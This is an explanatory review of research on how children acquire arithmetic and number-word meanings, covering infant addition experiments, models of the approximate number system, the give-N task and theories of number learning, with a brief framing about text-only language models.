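# Learning arithmetic from grounded experience: the evidence from children and adults, and what it implies for how language models acquire number concepts

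## What it means to learn arithmetic from grounded experience

Arithmetic is the part of mathematics that deals with numbers and operations on them, such as adding and subtracting. Children handle quantities for years before school teaches them numerals and signs. A four-year-old may know that two sweets and one more make three. Without sweets present, the same child may be unable to answer "What does two and one make?" and may see only marks on paper in "2 + 1". Many researchers conclude that arithmetic gets its meaning from experience with things, and that children attach words and signs to an understanding they already have. Language models are now a test case for this conclusion because these computer programs learn from enormous amounts of text and can do sums without having handled objects.

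Many four-year-olds can share sweets fairly by dealing them out, one for you and one for me, according to the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds education research. Even younger children know that adding sweets to a group gives more and that taking some away gives fewer. But even with the sweets in front of them, they may not know that adding a certain number and then removing the same number leaves as many as before.

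### Four abilities under one word

"Arithmetic" covers at least four abilities, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

Sensing quantity means perceiving, roughly or exactly, how many things there are by looking or listening. Psychologists call this quantity the set's numerosity, whether or not anybody names the number. Knowing number words means knowing that "three" applies only to sets of exactly three things; the exact number of items in a set is its cardinality. Carrying out an operation means working out how a change affects a quantity. Researchers call this non-symbolic arithmetic when the quantities are sets that the child sees or hears, without numerals or signs. Using written signs means reading and producing numerals and the operator signs +, − and =.

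Young children often have some of these abilities but lack the rest. Barner's (2025) survey of the field, *Numerical Cognition*, describes two-year-olds who can recite the number words up to ten but hand over a random handful when asked for three objects. Many children count properly by three and a half or four, but learning to count does not by itself teach them the arithmetic operations. When these children are told that a cup holds five objects, see one more added, and are asked whether there are now six or seven, they at first guess. Children do much better when they can count the result. Zur and Gelman (2004) had three- and four-year-olds play a game in which they predicted how many pretend doughnuts would be on a board after some were added or removed, then checked by counting.

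Children must also learn to connect written signs to the situations they describe. *Representing Addition and Subtraction*, a study of five-year-olds in their first year at school, describes this skill as translation in both directions. A child who has it can hear that Mary had three sweets, got five more and now has eight, and extract 3 + 5 = 8. The child can also invent a story to fit 5 − 3 = 2. Children do not make this link easily or automatically. The gap between children from richer and poorer homes is smaller when a tester slides discs under a cover than when the tester asks "How much is 3 and 2?", according to a review chapter in the National Academies' *Developmental Variation, Sociocultural Influences, and Difficulties in Mathematics*. However, Gilmore, McCarthy and Spelke (2007), in *Symbolic arithmetic knowledge without instruction*, found some ability to do symbolic addition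 in children who had not been taught it.

### The two non-verbal systems

Humans of all ages, and many other animals, appear to have two ways of perceiving quantity without words. The approximate number system estimates how many items are in a set, with an error that grows with the number of items. Parallel individuation keeps exact track of separate objects, but only up to about three or four at once.

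Cheng and Kibbe (2025) explain in *What Kinds of Computations Can Young Children Perform Over Non-Symbolic Representations* that the approximate number system stores a single magnitude for the whole set, larger for larger sets, and nothing about its individual members. Parallel individuation instead stores one pointer for each object. It has no separate representation of "three", only three pointers in use, which is why psychologists call its representation of number implicit.

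One reason to believe in two systems is an odd failure in infants. Barner reports that babies who watch one, two or three objects go into a box will search until they have found them all, but when four go in, they often find one and give up. An estimating system should easily distinguish four from one, because infants can tell apart quantities in a ratio of two to one. The result fits much better with a tracking system that fails outright once it runs out of pointers.

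The approximate system has its own signature, called the ratio effect. Two numbers are harder to tell apart the closer their ratio is to one. In Barner's example, most people who briefly see a picture of 50 apples and then one of 30 can say which had more. The task is harder with 40 and 30, and nearly impossible with 35 and 30. Difficulty depends on the ratio rather than the absolute difference, so 100 against 60 is as hard as 50 against 30.

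Psychologists have a standard model of this. Suppose that a set of *n* items produces an internal estimate that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centred on *n* with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. The number *w*, known as the Weber fraction, measures the person's imprecision. Faced with two sets, the person gets two noisy estimates and picks the larger. The difference between the estimates then follows a bell curve too, with its centre at *n*₁ − *n*₂ and a standard deviation of *w*√(*n*₁² + *n*₂²). The person is right whenever that difference comes out with the correct sign, which happens with probability

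$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{w\sqrt{n_1^2 + n_2^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Φ(0) is one half, the score of someone who is guessing. Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015) give the same formula in slightly different notation in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*.

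If *w* = 0.25, comparing 10 with 15 gives a numerator of 5 and a denominator of 0.25 × 18.03, or about 4.5. The result is 1.11, and Φ(1.11) gives an expected score of about 87%. For 20 against 30, the numerator and denominator both double, so the expected score is the same. For 14 against 15, the fraction falls to 0.19 and the expected score to about 58%, barely better than guessing, although anyone who can count would get this comparison right every time.

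A sharper sense of number does not help much with neighbouring numbers. *Effects of perceptual variables on numerosity comparison in 5–6-year-olds and adults* reports a mean Weber fraction (*w*) of 0.146 for children in its control condition and 0.174 in a condition with large elements. With a *w* of 0.146, the score given by the formula rises to 97% for 10 against 15, but reaches only 63% for 14 against 15. Getting 14 against 15 right 99% of the time would require a *w* of about 0.02, roughly a seventh of the control-condition value, and 99 against 100 would require about 0.003.

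The model is an idealisation, and children's results fit it only loosely. In a study of preschoolers by Mussolin, Nys and colleagues (2014), *Symbolic Number Abilities Predict Later Approximate Number System Acuity in Preschool Children*, accuracy was 83% when the sets had a ratio of 1:2, 81% at 2:3 and 60% at 3:4. The ratio effect predicts this order, but the model doesn't fit the size of the drops. A *w* large enough to bring the score at 1:2 down to 83% would give roughly 72% at 2:3 and 66% at 3:4. Lapses of attention may explain some of the mismatch, because they make children miss easy questions that the formula predicts they will almost always get right.

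In a rival version of the model, the mind places numbers on a logarithmic scale and the blur has the same width throughout. With *w* = 0.25, this version gives 87% and 58% for the same two comparisons, so scores alone will rarely distinguish the two versions. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* argues for the logarithmic version on the ground that the linear one fails when response times are also considered.

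A more serious problem is that *w* is an unreliable measure of a person. Dietrich and colleagues cite work in which children took the same test a week apart and their Weber fractions correlated at only 0.41, against 0.60 for adults. The value also changes with the ratios the experimenter uses. And a display with more dots usually differs in other ways, such as total area, so a participant can sometimes succeed by judging area instead of number. The ratio effect itself is well established, but claims that one child's number sense is better than another's, and that this explains their marks in mathematics, rest on much weaker measurements.

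### Grounding and the embodied view

A symbol is grounded when perception, action or some other causal link connects it to what it stands for. A child's word "dog" is grounded in the dogs the child has seen and patted. A dictionary definition only connects a word to more words, and the puzzle of how symbols could get their meaning from other symbols alone is called the symbol grounding problem. Grounded experience of number would be experience of sets, such as seeing or handling a group of objects, hearing a run of knocks or watching a pile grow.

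The embodied view makes the stronger claim that people build their concepts, including number, from bodily and perceptual experience, and that this experience remains part of the concept. On this view, an adult who thinks of seven still draws on something like fingers or positions in space. A person can insist on grounding and still reject the embodied view. For example, when a turnstile sends its count to a computer, the computer's numeral is causally linked to the people walking through, even though the system has no body or feeling.

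Number is harder to ground than a concept like "dog". *Representing Addition and Subtraction* explains that one can see the numeral 4 and one can see four items, but the number itself is a property of the collection, not of the numeral or the individual items. A blue cup is blue wherever it stands in a row, but the cup a child counts as "four" could be "six" if the child started from the other end. Pointing at things and saying a number word therefore still leaves the learner a lot to work out.

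### How a language model meets a number

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable values, which its developers train to predict the next piece of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model takes in and predicts. A token may be a single digit, a whole numeral, a word or part of a word. For each token, the model has an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the token in all its calculations.

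At the start of training, the embeddings are more or less random. The network receives a stretch of text, say "two sweets and one more make", and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's values, including the embeddings, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure specifies what a sweet is or that "two" is a number.

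"Seven" and "7" are different tokens with different embeddings. Before training, nothing connects them to each other or to seven of anything. They become connected to each other because they appear in similar contexts. Both come before "days of the week", and the text around them resembles the text around "six" and "8". Embeddings can acquire much of the structure of number this way, from usage alone.

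A text model encounters sets of seven things, such as the entries in a seven-item shopping list or a line with the same word typed seven times. But these are sets of tokens, and the model may never receive seven apples, or a picture of them, alongside the word "seven". Many current models also train on images, so the clearest case for this question is a model trained only on text.

### Order, sufficiency and necessity

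The claim that arithmetic comes from grounded experience involves three separate questions. The first is whether quantity comes before symbols in a child's development. The second is whether experience with quantities is enough to produce exact arithmetic. The third is whether anyone, or anything, could have the concept of number without that experience.

The evidence leans towards children handling amounts before they can calculate with words. *Preschoolers' Dot Enumeration Abilities Are Markers of Their Arithmetic Competence* cites a finding by Huttenlocher and colleagues that non-verbal arithmetic develops from about the age of two and precedes verbal calculation. However, Barner describes a dispute over whether the approximate system represents number at all. Some researchers hold that it contains the positive integers from birth, others suspect that people are judging area or some other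 correlate of number, and a third group would reserve the word "number" for cultural practices such as counting. On that last view, children have a feeling for amounts first and acquire number with the words. There is also influence in the other direction, since Mussolin and colleagues found that children's skill with number symbols predicted how sharp their approximate sense would be later.

Even if children have a sense of quantity first, other animals show that this sense and plenty of experience do not by themselves lead to exact number. Pigeons, mice, fish and monkeys all estimate quantities, and they deal with amounts of food and numbers of companions all their lives. Yet Barner points out that none of them has created symbols for large exact numbers. This does not prove that human children would fail too, because animals also lack much else that children have, above all language.

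The approximate system would be exact only if *w* were zero, and parallel individuation stops at about four. Reusing answers is also a problem. In arithmetic, the answer to one sum can always be used in another, but Cheng and Kibbe's earlier experiments found that children who had worked out an unknown quantity with the approximate system could not then use it in a new problem. In their 2025 study of 99 children aged about four to six, those who solved a problem with small exact sets could reuse the answer, but they found sums like 1 + 2 easier than working out what somebody had added to 1 to make 3. Neither system therefore lets children reuse answers with large numbers. Something else must help them get to 14 + 1 = 15, and number words and counting are the obvious candidates.

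The order in which abilities develop also doesn't show that the later ones require the earlier ones. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some walk without ever crawling. It is difficult to test whether number concepts require grounded experience, because every child in every experiment has lived among objects since birth, and researchers cannot take that experience away to see what fails to develop. Even a child who cannot see has touch and hearing. Text-only language models are interesting here because they have no such experience, although the people who wrote their training text did. If a model of this kind turned out to have a concept of number, it would show that a learner can acquire the concept without grounded experience of its own, but not that the concept could have arisen in a world where nobody had such experience.

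## Experiments on infants and preschoolers who have not been taught arithmetic

If children deal with quantities before they learn symbols, experiments should show them adding and subtracting before anyone has taught them how. Infants offer the cleanest test because they know no number words. Preschoolers can answer questions and complete dozens of trials, but most have already learned some counting.

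### Wynn's dolls

In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn reported in *Nature* that five-month-olds could work out 1 + 1 and 2 − 1. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) describes the procedure. An infant saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a small puppet stage. A screen came up and hid the doll, and then a second doll went behind the screen through a side door. The infant saw it arrive but never saw the two dolls together. When the screen dropped, the stage held either two dolls or, if the experimenter had secretly removed one, only one.

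Other infants saw a subtraction. Two dolls stood on the stage, the screen hid them, and a hand visibly removed one. The screen then dropped to reveal one doll or, impossibly, two. Each infant watched the same operation six times, with right and wrong outcomes alternating, and Wynn's team measured how long the infant looked each time.

The infants looked longer at the wrong outcomes, although they had shown no reliable preference between one doll and two beforehand. This method, called violation of expectation, relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they did not expect. A long look at a single doll after 1 + 1 therefore suggests that the infant expected two. In a further experiment the outcome of 1 + 1 was either two dolls or three, and infants looked longer at three. If they had expected only more dolls than before, they should have accepted either outcome. Wynn concluded that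 humans are "innately endowed with arithmetical abilities", and proposed that the infant's mind holds a single symbol for the number of dolls behind the screen.

### Familiar sights and tracked objects

Moore and Cocas, in *Perception Precedes Computation* (2006), point out a flaw in Wynn's design. The wrong outcome matched what infants had seen on the stage just before the screen came up, with one doll in the addition and two in the subtraction. Infants who wanted another look at that scene would produce Wynn's result without expecting anything about number. Babies usually prefer new sights to old ones, but after only a brief look at something they often return to it, probably because they have not finished taking it in. This explanation doesn't cover the experiment with three dolls, where neither outcome matched the opening scene. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed a version of it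 in 2002 that added a second preference, for displays with more objects.

Moore and Cocas tested the idea with flickering checkerboards on a computer screen instead of dolls. In their first experiment, 62 infants showed Wynn's pattern, but only on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. In the second, 89 infants could look at the opening display until they lost interest. Infants who calculate should still have looked longer at the wrong outcome, while infants who go by familiarity should now have preferred the new display, which showed the correct outcome.

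The results did not clearly support either prediction. After 1 + 1, infants looked at two checkerboards for 9.6 seconds on average and at one for 8.3, which leans towards the familiarity account, but the overall difference between the addition and subtraction groups was not reliable. Girls tended to behave as Wynn would predict, and boys as the familiarity account would. I would give that difference little weight, because Moore and Cocas had not expected it and the result was not significant for either sex alone.

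Other laboratories gave infants extra time with the displays and still found Wynn's effect, so familiarity alone probably does not explain it.

A second rival explanation relies on parallel individuation. An infant who keeps a pointer on each doll can notice when a doll is missing, or when one that was taken away is still there, without any idea of "two". Claudia Uller and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in 1999. Infants looked longer at the wrong outcome when the first object was on the stage before the screen went up, but not when both objects were placed behind a screen already in place. The sum is the same in both cases, but in the second case the infant has to imagine the whole scene.

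Bremner, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Young infants' visual fixation patterns in addition and subtraction tasks*, repeated Wynn's procedure on 34 infants aged four and five months, using two squeaking toy men. They used an eye tracker to see which object the infants looked at. The infants looked at impossible outcomes for 17.8 seconds on average and at possible ones for 10.4, and 31 of the 34 looked longer at the impossible ones.

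The false subtraction is the informative case. A hand takes away the left-hand man, but both men are there when the screen drops. If infants like the familiar scene, they should look at both men equally. If they notice that the number is wrong, they should pay extra attention to both men, because both make up the wrong total. If they track objects, they should look mainly at the man who ought to be gone. Of the 17 infants who saw the subtraction, 15 looked longer at the left-hand man. After an addition, when both men were supposed to be there, only 10 of 17 did.

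This favours tracking, with some reservations. The difference between 15 and 10 infants is significant only on a one-tailed test, although the looking times gave a clearer result. Bremner and colleagues also concede that an infant who noticed a wrong number might look especially hard at the object that made it wrong. In the false addition, infants did not look significantly more at the empty place where the second man should have been.

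On the tracking account, an infant needs to follow only one object, and what the infant knows amounts to 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Whether that counts as arithmetic is partly a matter of definition. It would not lead to larger sums, because infants can track only three or four objects at once. Koleen McCrink and Wynn tested nine-month-olds with sets too large to track this way, in an experiment published in 2004. However, it had only 13 infants for each operation, and only one of the two operations gave a significant difference when analysed separately.

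### How far to trust the infant results

Christodoulou and colleagues combined 12 studies of Wynn's effect, covering 550 infants in 26 separate groups. On average, infants looked longer at the wrong outcome by 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48. The difference was in this direction in 22 of the 26 groups and was significant in 12.

Such an average is too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Christodoulou and colleagues ran five checks for this and got conflicting results. In one, the number of significant results was about what would be expected from the studies' sample sizes and effects. Another estimated that five unfavourable results were missing and lowered the average to 0.24. A third, called PEESE, uses the relation between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a very large study would find, and this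 estimate was close to zero. The researchers judged that the bias was moderate and the effect probably real, partly because PEESE can correct too much when studies are few and small.

The effect was also reliable with puppet stages (0.39) but not with computer displays (0.22), although the difference between the two was not significant. A person moving dolls by hand knows which outcome is coming and may unintentionally present the wrong one differently, which a computer cannot do.

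The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack is more critical in Replication Index's *Baby Einstein*. Schimmack argues that the meta-analysis's splitting of each article into subgroups hides the bias, because authors select for success in the test that carries their main conclusion. Of 14 such main tests, Schimmack counted 11 significant results. After correcting for inflated results, Schimmack estimated that studies this small had an average success rate of 35%, so 11 or more successes in 14 attempts would occur about once in a thousand times. Schimmack also estimated that only about two of the 11 successes would succeed again in an exact repeat. With so few studies, this estimate is very uncertain, and it depends on which test one takes to be the main one. But Wynn's first two results were also marginal, with *p* values of 0.046 and 0.047, the second on a one-tailed test.

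A recent test of another infant finding gives more reason for caution. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds could learn an abstract pattern such as "ga ti ti" and notice when new syllables broke it. Across three experiments, 46 of 48 infants listened longer to the broken pattern, a more lopsided result than Bremner's 31 of 34. Dozens of studies followed, and a meta-analysis found a positive average effect. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) then tested the finding in 30 laboratories with a plan fixed in advance, and its analysis of 650 infants gave strong evidence that there was no effect. The study was not an exact repeat, because it used new syllables and a wider range of ages, and a failure with syllables does not prove that Wynn's effect would fail too. It does show that near-unanimous small experiments and a positive meta-analysis can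 both mislead. No test of infant addition on this scale appears to have been published.

Young infants may well keep track of a hidden object and notice when it is present and should not be, but experiments have not proven that they calculate with numbers.

### Adding dots without counting

The evidence from preschoolers is firmer. In *Abstract number and arithmetic in preschool children*, Barth, La Mont and colleagues (2005) showed five-year-olds short computer animations. A group of blue dots appeared and a box covered it. A second group of blue dots then moved behind the same box. Finally, red dots appeared, and the child said whether there were more blue or red dots. The groups were too large and appeared too briefly for the children to count. The 17 children were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did worse as the total number of blue dots and the number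 of red dots got closer, from a ratio of 4:7 to 4:5.

A child might answer such questions correctly without adding, so the experimenters controlled for other strategies. The larger set had smaller dots and less total area on half the trials, and larger dots and more total area on the other half, so a child who judged by area would score 50%. The red set also outnumbered each blue group on its own, so a child who forgot one of the blue groups would always answer "red" and be right half the time. A child who assumed that two groups must contain more dots than one would always answer "blue" and also be right half the time. No mixture of these habits would produce a score of 66%. However, the children were somewhat biased towards "blue", and their success was much less clear on trials where blue was the smaller set.

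In another version, children compared the sum of two groups of dots with a rapid series of tones, so they could not simply match one picture to another. They again scored 66%. Barth, Beckmann and Spelke (2008), in *Nonsymbolic, Approximate Arithmetic in Children*, had 16 kindergarten children, about six years old, add a series of sounds to a group of dots. These children scored 73%. They did no better on problems that they could solve by ignoring the sounds (68%) than on problems where that shortcut failed (74%). However, five of the 16 children gave answers consistent with the shortcut.

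The children in the 2005 study showed no relevant knowledge when the experimenters gave them the same kind of addition problem in words. Their ability to add dots therefore does not seem to come from spoken sums they had already learned. However, Gilmore and colleagues later had more success with approximate symbolic problems.

### What adding does to an estimate

In the 2005 study, a separate group of children who only compared one blue set with one red set scored 67%, almost the same as the children who added. Adding seemed to cost nothing. The standard model of the approximate number system gives a reason to look more closely. If the child estimates two groups of *a* and *b* dots separately, and the errors are independent, the error of the sum has a standard deviation of

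$$\sigma_{a+b} = w\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

The error in the sum of two separate estimates is smaller than *w*(*a* + *b*), the error from estimating all the dots at once, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With *w* = 0.25, the sum of 25 and 15 dots has an error of about 7.3, while a single group of 40 has an error of 10. Children should therefore be slightly more accurate when they add two groups than when they estimate a single group of the same total size. If they aren't, holding and combining the estimates must add error.

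Cheng and Kibbe (2023) found such a loss in *Development of precision of non-symbolic arithmetic operations in 4-6-year-old children*. They gave 72 children three versions of a task in which the child compared an alligator's buttons with a cheetah's. In the first, the alligator hid one pile in a cup. In the second, two piles went into the cup one after the other, so the child had to add them. In the third, the cup already held an unknown number of buttons, which were tipped onto a visible pile. The child saw the pile before and after and had to work out how many buttons had come from the cup, as in 5 + □ = 17.

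Children were generally better than chance at all three tasks, but less precise when they had to add or find the missing number than when they only had to remember one pile. Between the ages of four and six they improved at remembering and adding, but not at finding the missing number. These comparisons are weakened because every child did the memory task first, so tiredness may have lowered the later scores, and because the researchers did not strictly control the total area of the buttons.

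Some preschoolers can halve a quantity. Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Effects of intelligence and approximate number system on the non-symbolic division ability*, tested 38 Korean children aged four to six who had never had lessons in division. A magic wand reduced a hidden set of rectangles to a half or a quarter, and the children judged whether the result was larger or smaller than another set. They were right 72% of the time for halves and 70% for quarters. They were not entirely untaught, because they had first watched the wand turn two rectangles into one and had done six practice problems with feedback for each type of division.

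### Exact answers with a few blocks

In dot experiments, children only have to judge which set is larger. Susan Levine, Nancy Jordan and Janellen Huttenlocher devised a task that requires an exact answer but no number words. *Preschoolers' Dot Enumeration Abilities Are Markers of Their Arithmetic Competence* describes a version for children aged three and a half to nearly five. The experimenter puts some blocks on a mat, covers them, and slides more blocks under the cover or takes some out. The experimenter then asks the child, who has a separate mat, to "make your mat look just like mine". For 2 + 1, the child should put down three blocks.

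Children begin to solve such problems at about two, and at four they tend to manage additions better than removals. Cheng and Kibbe report that children between four and six still do better on non-verbal problems than on similar spoken ones. So for years a child can produce the right number of blocks for a problem but struggle with the same problem in words. Children may still use words to solve the block problems, though. In the study with three- and four-year-olds, participants had to be able to count aloud to at least five, and no total was larger than five, so some may have counted silently. Others may have pictured the hidden blocks and copied the picture.

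### Using an answer again

Cheng and Kibbe (2025) tested whether children could add small sets and reuse the answer. An elephant collected 1 + 1 buttons in a cup and a pig collected 1 + 2, but the children never saw either total. They then saw two unequal piles and had to choose whose cup would make the piles equal. In each of two experiments, about 80% chose correctly, so most could work out a small sum and use it in a new problem.

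Children had more trouble finding a missing number. In the first experiment, 65% of children chose correctly when they had to work out what each cup had added to a pile. But the cup that added more buttons also always left the larger pile, so children could succeed by remembering the piles. In the second experiment, both cups left a pile of three, and the score fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Some children apparently found the missing number, because those who balanced the piles correctly also did better when the experimenter asked directly what was in the cups.

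In Cheng and Kibbe's earlier study with large sets, children failed to reuse their answers. They had understood the task, since they could balance the piles when all the quantities were visible. Cheng and Kibbe suggest that the pointers may explain the success with small sets, but they accept that some children may have silently counted "one, two, three". If so, the ability to reuse an answer may depend partly on number words.

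### Order and exactness

These experiments are good evidence that children can combine and compare quantities before they can do spoken or written sums. They are weaker evidence that children can do so before they know any number symbols, because nearly all the preschoolers were old enough to know some number words. Only the infants certainly knew no number symbols, and their results are the least well established.

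The experiments also don't test exact arithmetic with larger numbers. In the dot tasks, the closest comparison was usually 4:5, such as a sum of 40 against a set of 50. Under the standard model with *w* = 0.25, a child who adds 25 and 15 dots and compares the result with 41 would be right only about 53% of the time. The block and cup tasks require exact answers, but only for totals that a child can track with pointers or count on one hand. None of these experiments shows a child without number words working out that 8 + 5 is 13 rather than 12 or 14.

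## Studies of how children learn what number words mean

Exact arithmetic with larger numbers seems to require number words, so it matters how children learn what those words mean. Psychologists mostly study this with the give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child to hand over exactly N objects.

### The give-N task

Silver, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, gave the task to 143 American children aged from 3 years 4 months to 4 years 3 months. Each child used a plate and ten plastic fish to feed a bear puppet. The experimenter asked for one fish and then for two. After a correct answer the experimenter asked for the next number up, and after a wrong one for the next number down, until the child had succeeded twice at some number and failed twice at the one above it. Psychologists call a child who can give two but not three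 a two-knower. The child must also give two only when asked for two, so Carey and Barner, in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, do not count a child who hands over two objects whatever the request.

Middle-class American children can recite the number words up to about "ten" soon after they turn two. They learn the meaning of "one" first. They learn "two" six to nine months later, according to *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings* (Barner, 2017), and then "three" and sometimes "four". Children at these levels are called subset-knowers because they know the meanings of only some of the words they can recite. At about three and a half or four, they begin to give the right number of objects when asked for any number they can count to. When asked for seven, they count up to "seven" and hand over everything they have counted. They seem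 to have grasped the cardinal principle, which is that the last word of a correct count is the number of objects counted.

Subset-knowers generally don't try to count when someone asks for a number of objects. If they do count six things and the experimenter then asks how many there are, many count again or say some other number. Even those who answer "six" may be unable to hand over six. Hartmann and Fritz (2021), in *Language and mathematics*, describe children at the earliest stage as "grabbers", who hand over a random amount and may insist that it is right. But they do know that the words have something to do with quantity. Children who did not know "four" pointed to the picture with several balloons when Karen Wynn asked to see "four balloons", but not when she used the nonsense phrase "blicket balloons".

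The levels are less distinct than this description suggests, because children seem to have a weak grasp of the next number word or two before they can give that many objects. Silver and colleagues also showed the children two pictures and asked, for example, which had four ducks. Children were right 88% of the time when at least one of the two numbers was within their level. When both numbers were above their level, they scored 57%, slightly better than guessing, if the smaller was only one or two above it, and 51% if the smaller was further above.

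Barner's survey of the evidence finds no children who can give five objects when asked but not six, but Silver and colleagues classified 15 children as such "five-knowers". Nobody can easily track five separate objects at once, so a true five-knower would need another way to learn the word. However, a child who has started to count and sometimes makes mistakes at six would be classified the same way.

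### What children know when they pass

Psychologists long treated the cardinal principle as a single insight. Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Carey proposed in 2008 that children notice that "two" means one more than "one" and "three" one more than "two", and conclude that every word in the counting list means one more than the word before it. If so, children who pass give-N should know that a box of four frogs holds five after one more goes in. Sarnecka and Carey asked children to choose between "five" and "six", and those who had passed give-N did better on average than those who hadn't.

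A few very capable children produced most of that difference. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) sorted children who had passed give-N by how high they could count. Those who could count no higher than 19 guessed, even about numbers like four and five. Those who could count to about 30 did slightly better with small numbers but guessed about numbers in the teens. Only children who could count past 30 succeeded as a group with the small numbers, and they still struggled with larger ones. Even the weakest counters could say which word comes after "four", so they knew the order of the words but not that moving one word along means adding one object.

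Children cannot apply the rule to all the numbers they can count to until about five and a half, roughly two years after most of them pass give-N. They also take time to learn that two matching sets have the same number of items. In an experiment that Carey and Barner describe, children shared 15 sweets equally among three people, counted one person's share, and were then asked how many sweets each of the others had. Most five-year-olds knew, but four-year-olds did not.

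So passing give-N may mean only that a child has mastered the routine of counting up to the requested word and then handing over the counted objects. That routine still seems to matter for later learning. When experimenters trained children on the one-more rule, those who had already passed give-N improved, but subset-knowers who started with equally poor knowledge of the rule did not. Carey and Barner leave open whether passing also involves some new understanding.

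### Innate principles or a learned list

In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel proposed that children know the principles of counting before they learn to count. One is the cardinal principle. The others are that each object gets exactly one word, that the words keep a fixed order, that things of any kind can be counted, and that it doesn't matter which object comes first. The best evidence comes from how young children count and judge counts. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, reports that they will start from a different object on request but reject a count that skips or repeats an object. Some keep to a fixed order of words before they have learned the whole conventional list.

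Children take a year or more to get from understanding "one" to understanding "four", but Spelke points out that they might already have these concepts and still find the words hard to learn. A child who hears "seven" but can only estimate the size of the set may take it for six on one occasion and eight on another. A fair test of whether children have the concepts must therefore avoid number words.

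Véronique Izard and colleagues devised such a test for children just under three. The children saw either five or six identical finger puppets on a tree with six branches, so five puppets left one branch empty and six filled the tree. The puppets went into a box, and the children had to put them back on the tree. When there had been six, the experimenter secretly removed one, so the children could never find more than five. They searched longer for another puppet when there had been six, which shows that they had used the branches to keep track of an exact set.

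But when one puppet joined five in the box, or left six, the children no longer knew whether to expect a sixth. They managed the same changes with two or three puppets. In another version, a puppet left the box and either the same puppet or an identical-looking one came back. Children restored the full set in the first case but not in the second, although the number was the same in both. They seemed to track particular puppets rather than how many there were. Another possible explanation is that an exchange of puppets is harder to remember, although Izard's team matched the two events for length and complexity. This result is the strongest evidence against innate knowledge of exact number.

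Carey holds that children construct number concepts. Carey (2004) offers bootstrapping as an answer to critics who doubted that any learning mechanism could change a child's concepts so radically. In this account, the child first memorises the count list as a string of placeholders, so "six" is only the word after "five" and before "seven". Meanwhile, the child learns "one", "two" and "three" by matching sets to remembered models, such as a pair of fingers for "two". The child then notices that one step along the list goes with one more object in the set, and extends this pattern to the rest of the list.

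This account explains why children learn the first few number words one at a time, and why this stops at three or four, which is also the limit of parallel individuation. Its main difficulty is the frog test, which shows that many children who pass give-N do not know that each next word means one more. According to the account, they should have learned this by comparing the counting list with the sets.

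Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield also objected on logical grounds that knowing "one", "two" and "three" is compatible with countless rules for the later words, including one in which the numbers start over after "ten", so that "eleven" means one. They argue that a child who never considers such rules must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers. The philosopher Georges Rey made a related criticism, and Carey (2014) replies that bootstrapping can produce concepts the child could not have expressed before.

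### Grammar, estimates and procedures

Spelke proposes that children learn number concepts mainly through grammar rather than counting. In this account, they first learn noun phrases such as "a cup" and "the cat", which name kinds of object. They then learn that "two dogs" can refer to the same animals as "Rover and Fido". Next they connect such phrases to the approximate number system, so that "three dogs" stands for a set that has exactly three members and is larger than the set for "two dogs". Finally they use ordinary grammar to build phrases such as "three cows and two horses", which describe larger exact sets, and attach new words such as "five" to them. Grammar thus combines the exactness of parallel individuation with the range of the approximate system.

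Spelke cites research in which preschoolers could solve "two bricks in this box and I put in two more" well before "What do two and two make?" This fits the proposal, although bricks also give the child something to picture. A study of Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon, who start school and learn to count at very different ages, is better evidence. Some could count out any number but failed a test of exact equality similar to Izard's, and others passed it before they mastered counting. At any given age, children who know more nouns also know more number words, but Barner notes that some children may simply learn all words faster.

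The weak point of Spelke's proposal is the role it gives the approximate system. Carey and Barner describe an experiment in which 60 children who had recently passed give-N learned to pick the picture with ten animals from a pair, for example ten against 20. When the animals and their arrangement changed, the children chose correctly only 52% of the time for ten against 20 and 50% for ten against 30. They could easily see which set was larger, but they apparently had not linked "ten" to an approximate size. Spelke could answer that the proposal at first requires this link only for the smallest number words. Silver and colleagues also found that children matched words to pictures more accurately when the ratio between the two sets was large, which suggests that estimates help. But if the exactness comes from object tracking and grammar, it is not clear how much the estimates add.

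Barner argues that number words do not get their meanings from perception, and that children learn small and large numbers in unrelated ways. For "one", "two" and "three", they use concepts they already need for grammar, such as the difference between singular and plural. Some languages also have a dual, a form for exactly two things. In central Slovenia, where the dialect has a dual, about half of children know "one" or "two" by 24 months, compared with almost no English-speaking American children. Children who learn Slovenian dialects without a dual have no such advantage. Yet at age four, the central Slovenian children could barely count to ten, while American children could count to 30 or 40. The requests given to children in *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?* had no singular, dual or plural forms, so their grammar could not give away the answer.

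Bilingual subset-knowers were more likely to be at different levels in their two languages than at the same level, and knowing "three" in one language did not predict knowing it in the other. But almost all bilingual children who could count out any number in one language could do so in both. This suggests that children learn words like "two" separately in each language, as they do other vocabulary, but carry over the skill of counting from one language to the other.

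For larger numbers, Barner proposes that children follow counting procedures for years without understanding them. They learn the one-more rule from many examples, perhaps while learning to add by "counting on" from the first number instead of starting again from one. This fits the long delay after give-N. However, no finite set of examples can rule out that the numbers eventually start over. Barner suggests that children may assume the words follow the same order as their sense of amount, in which amounts keep growing. Perception would then limit the rules that children consider, even if it does not supply the meanings.

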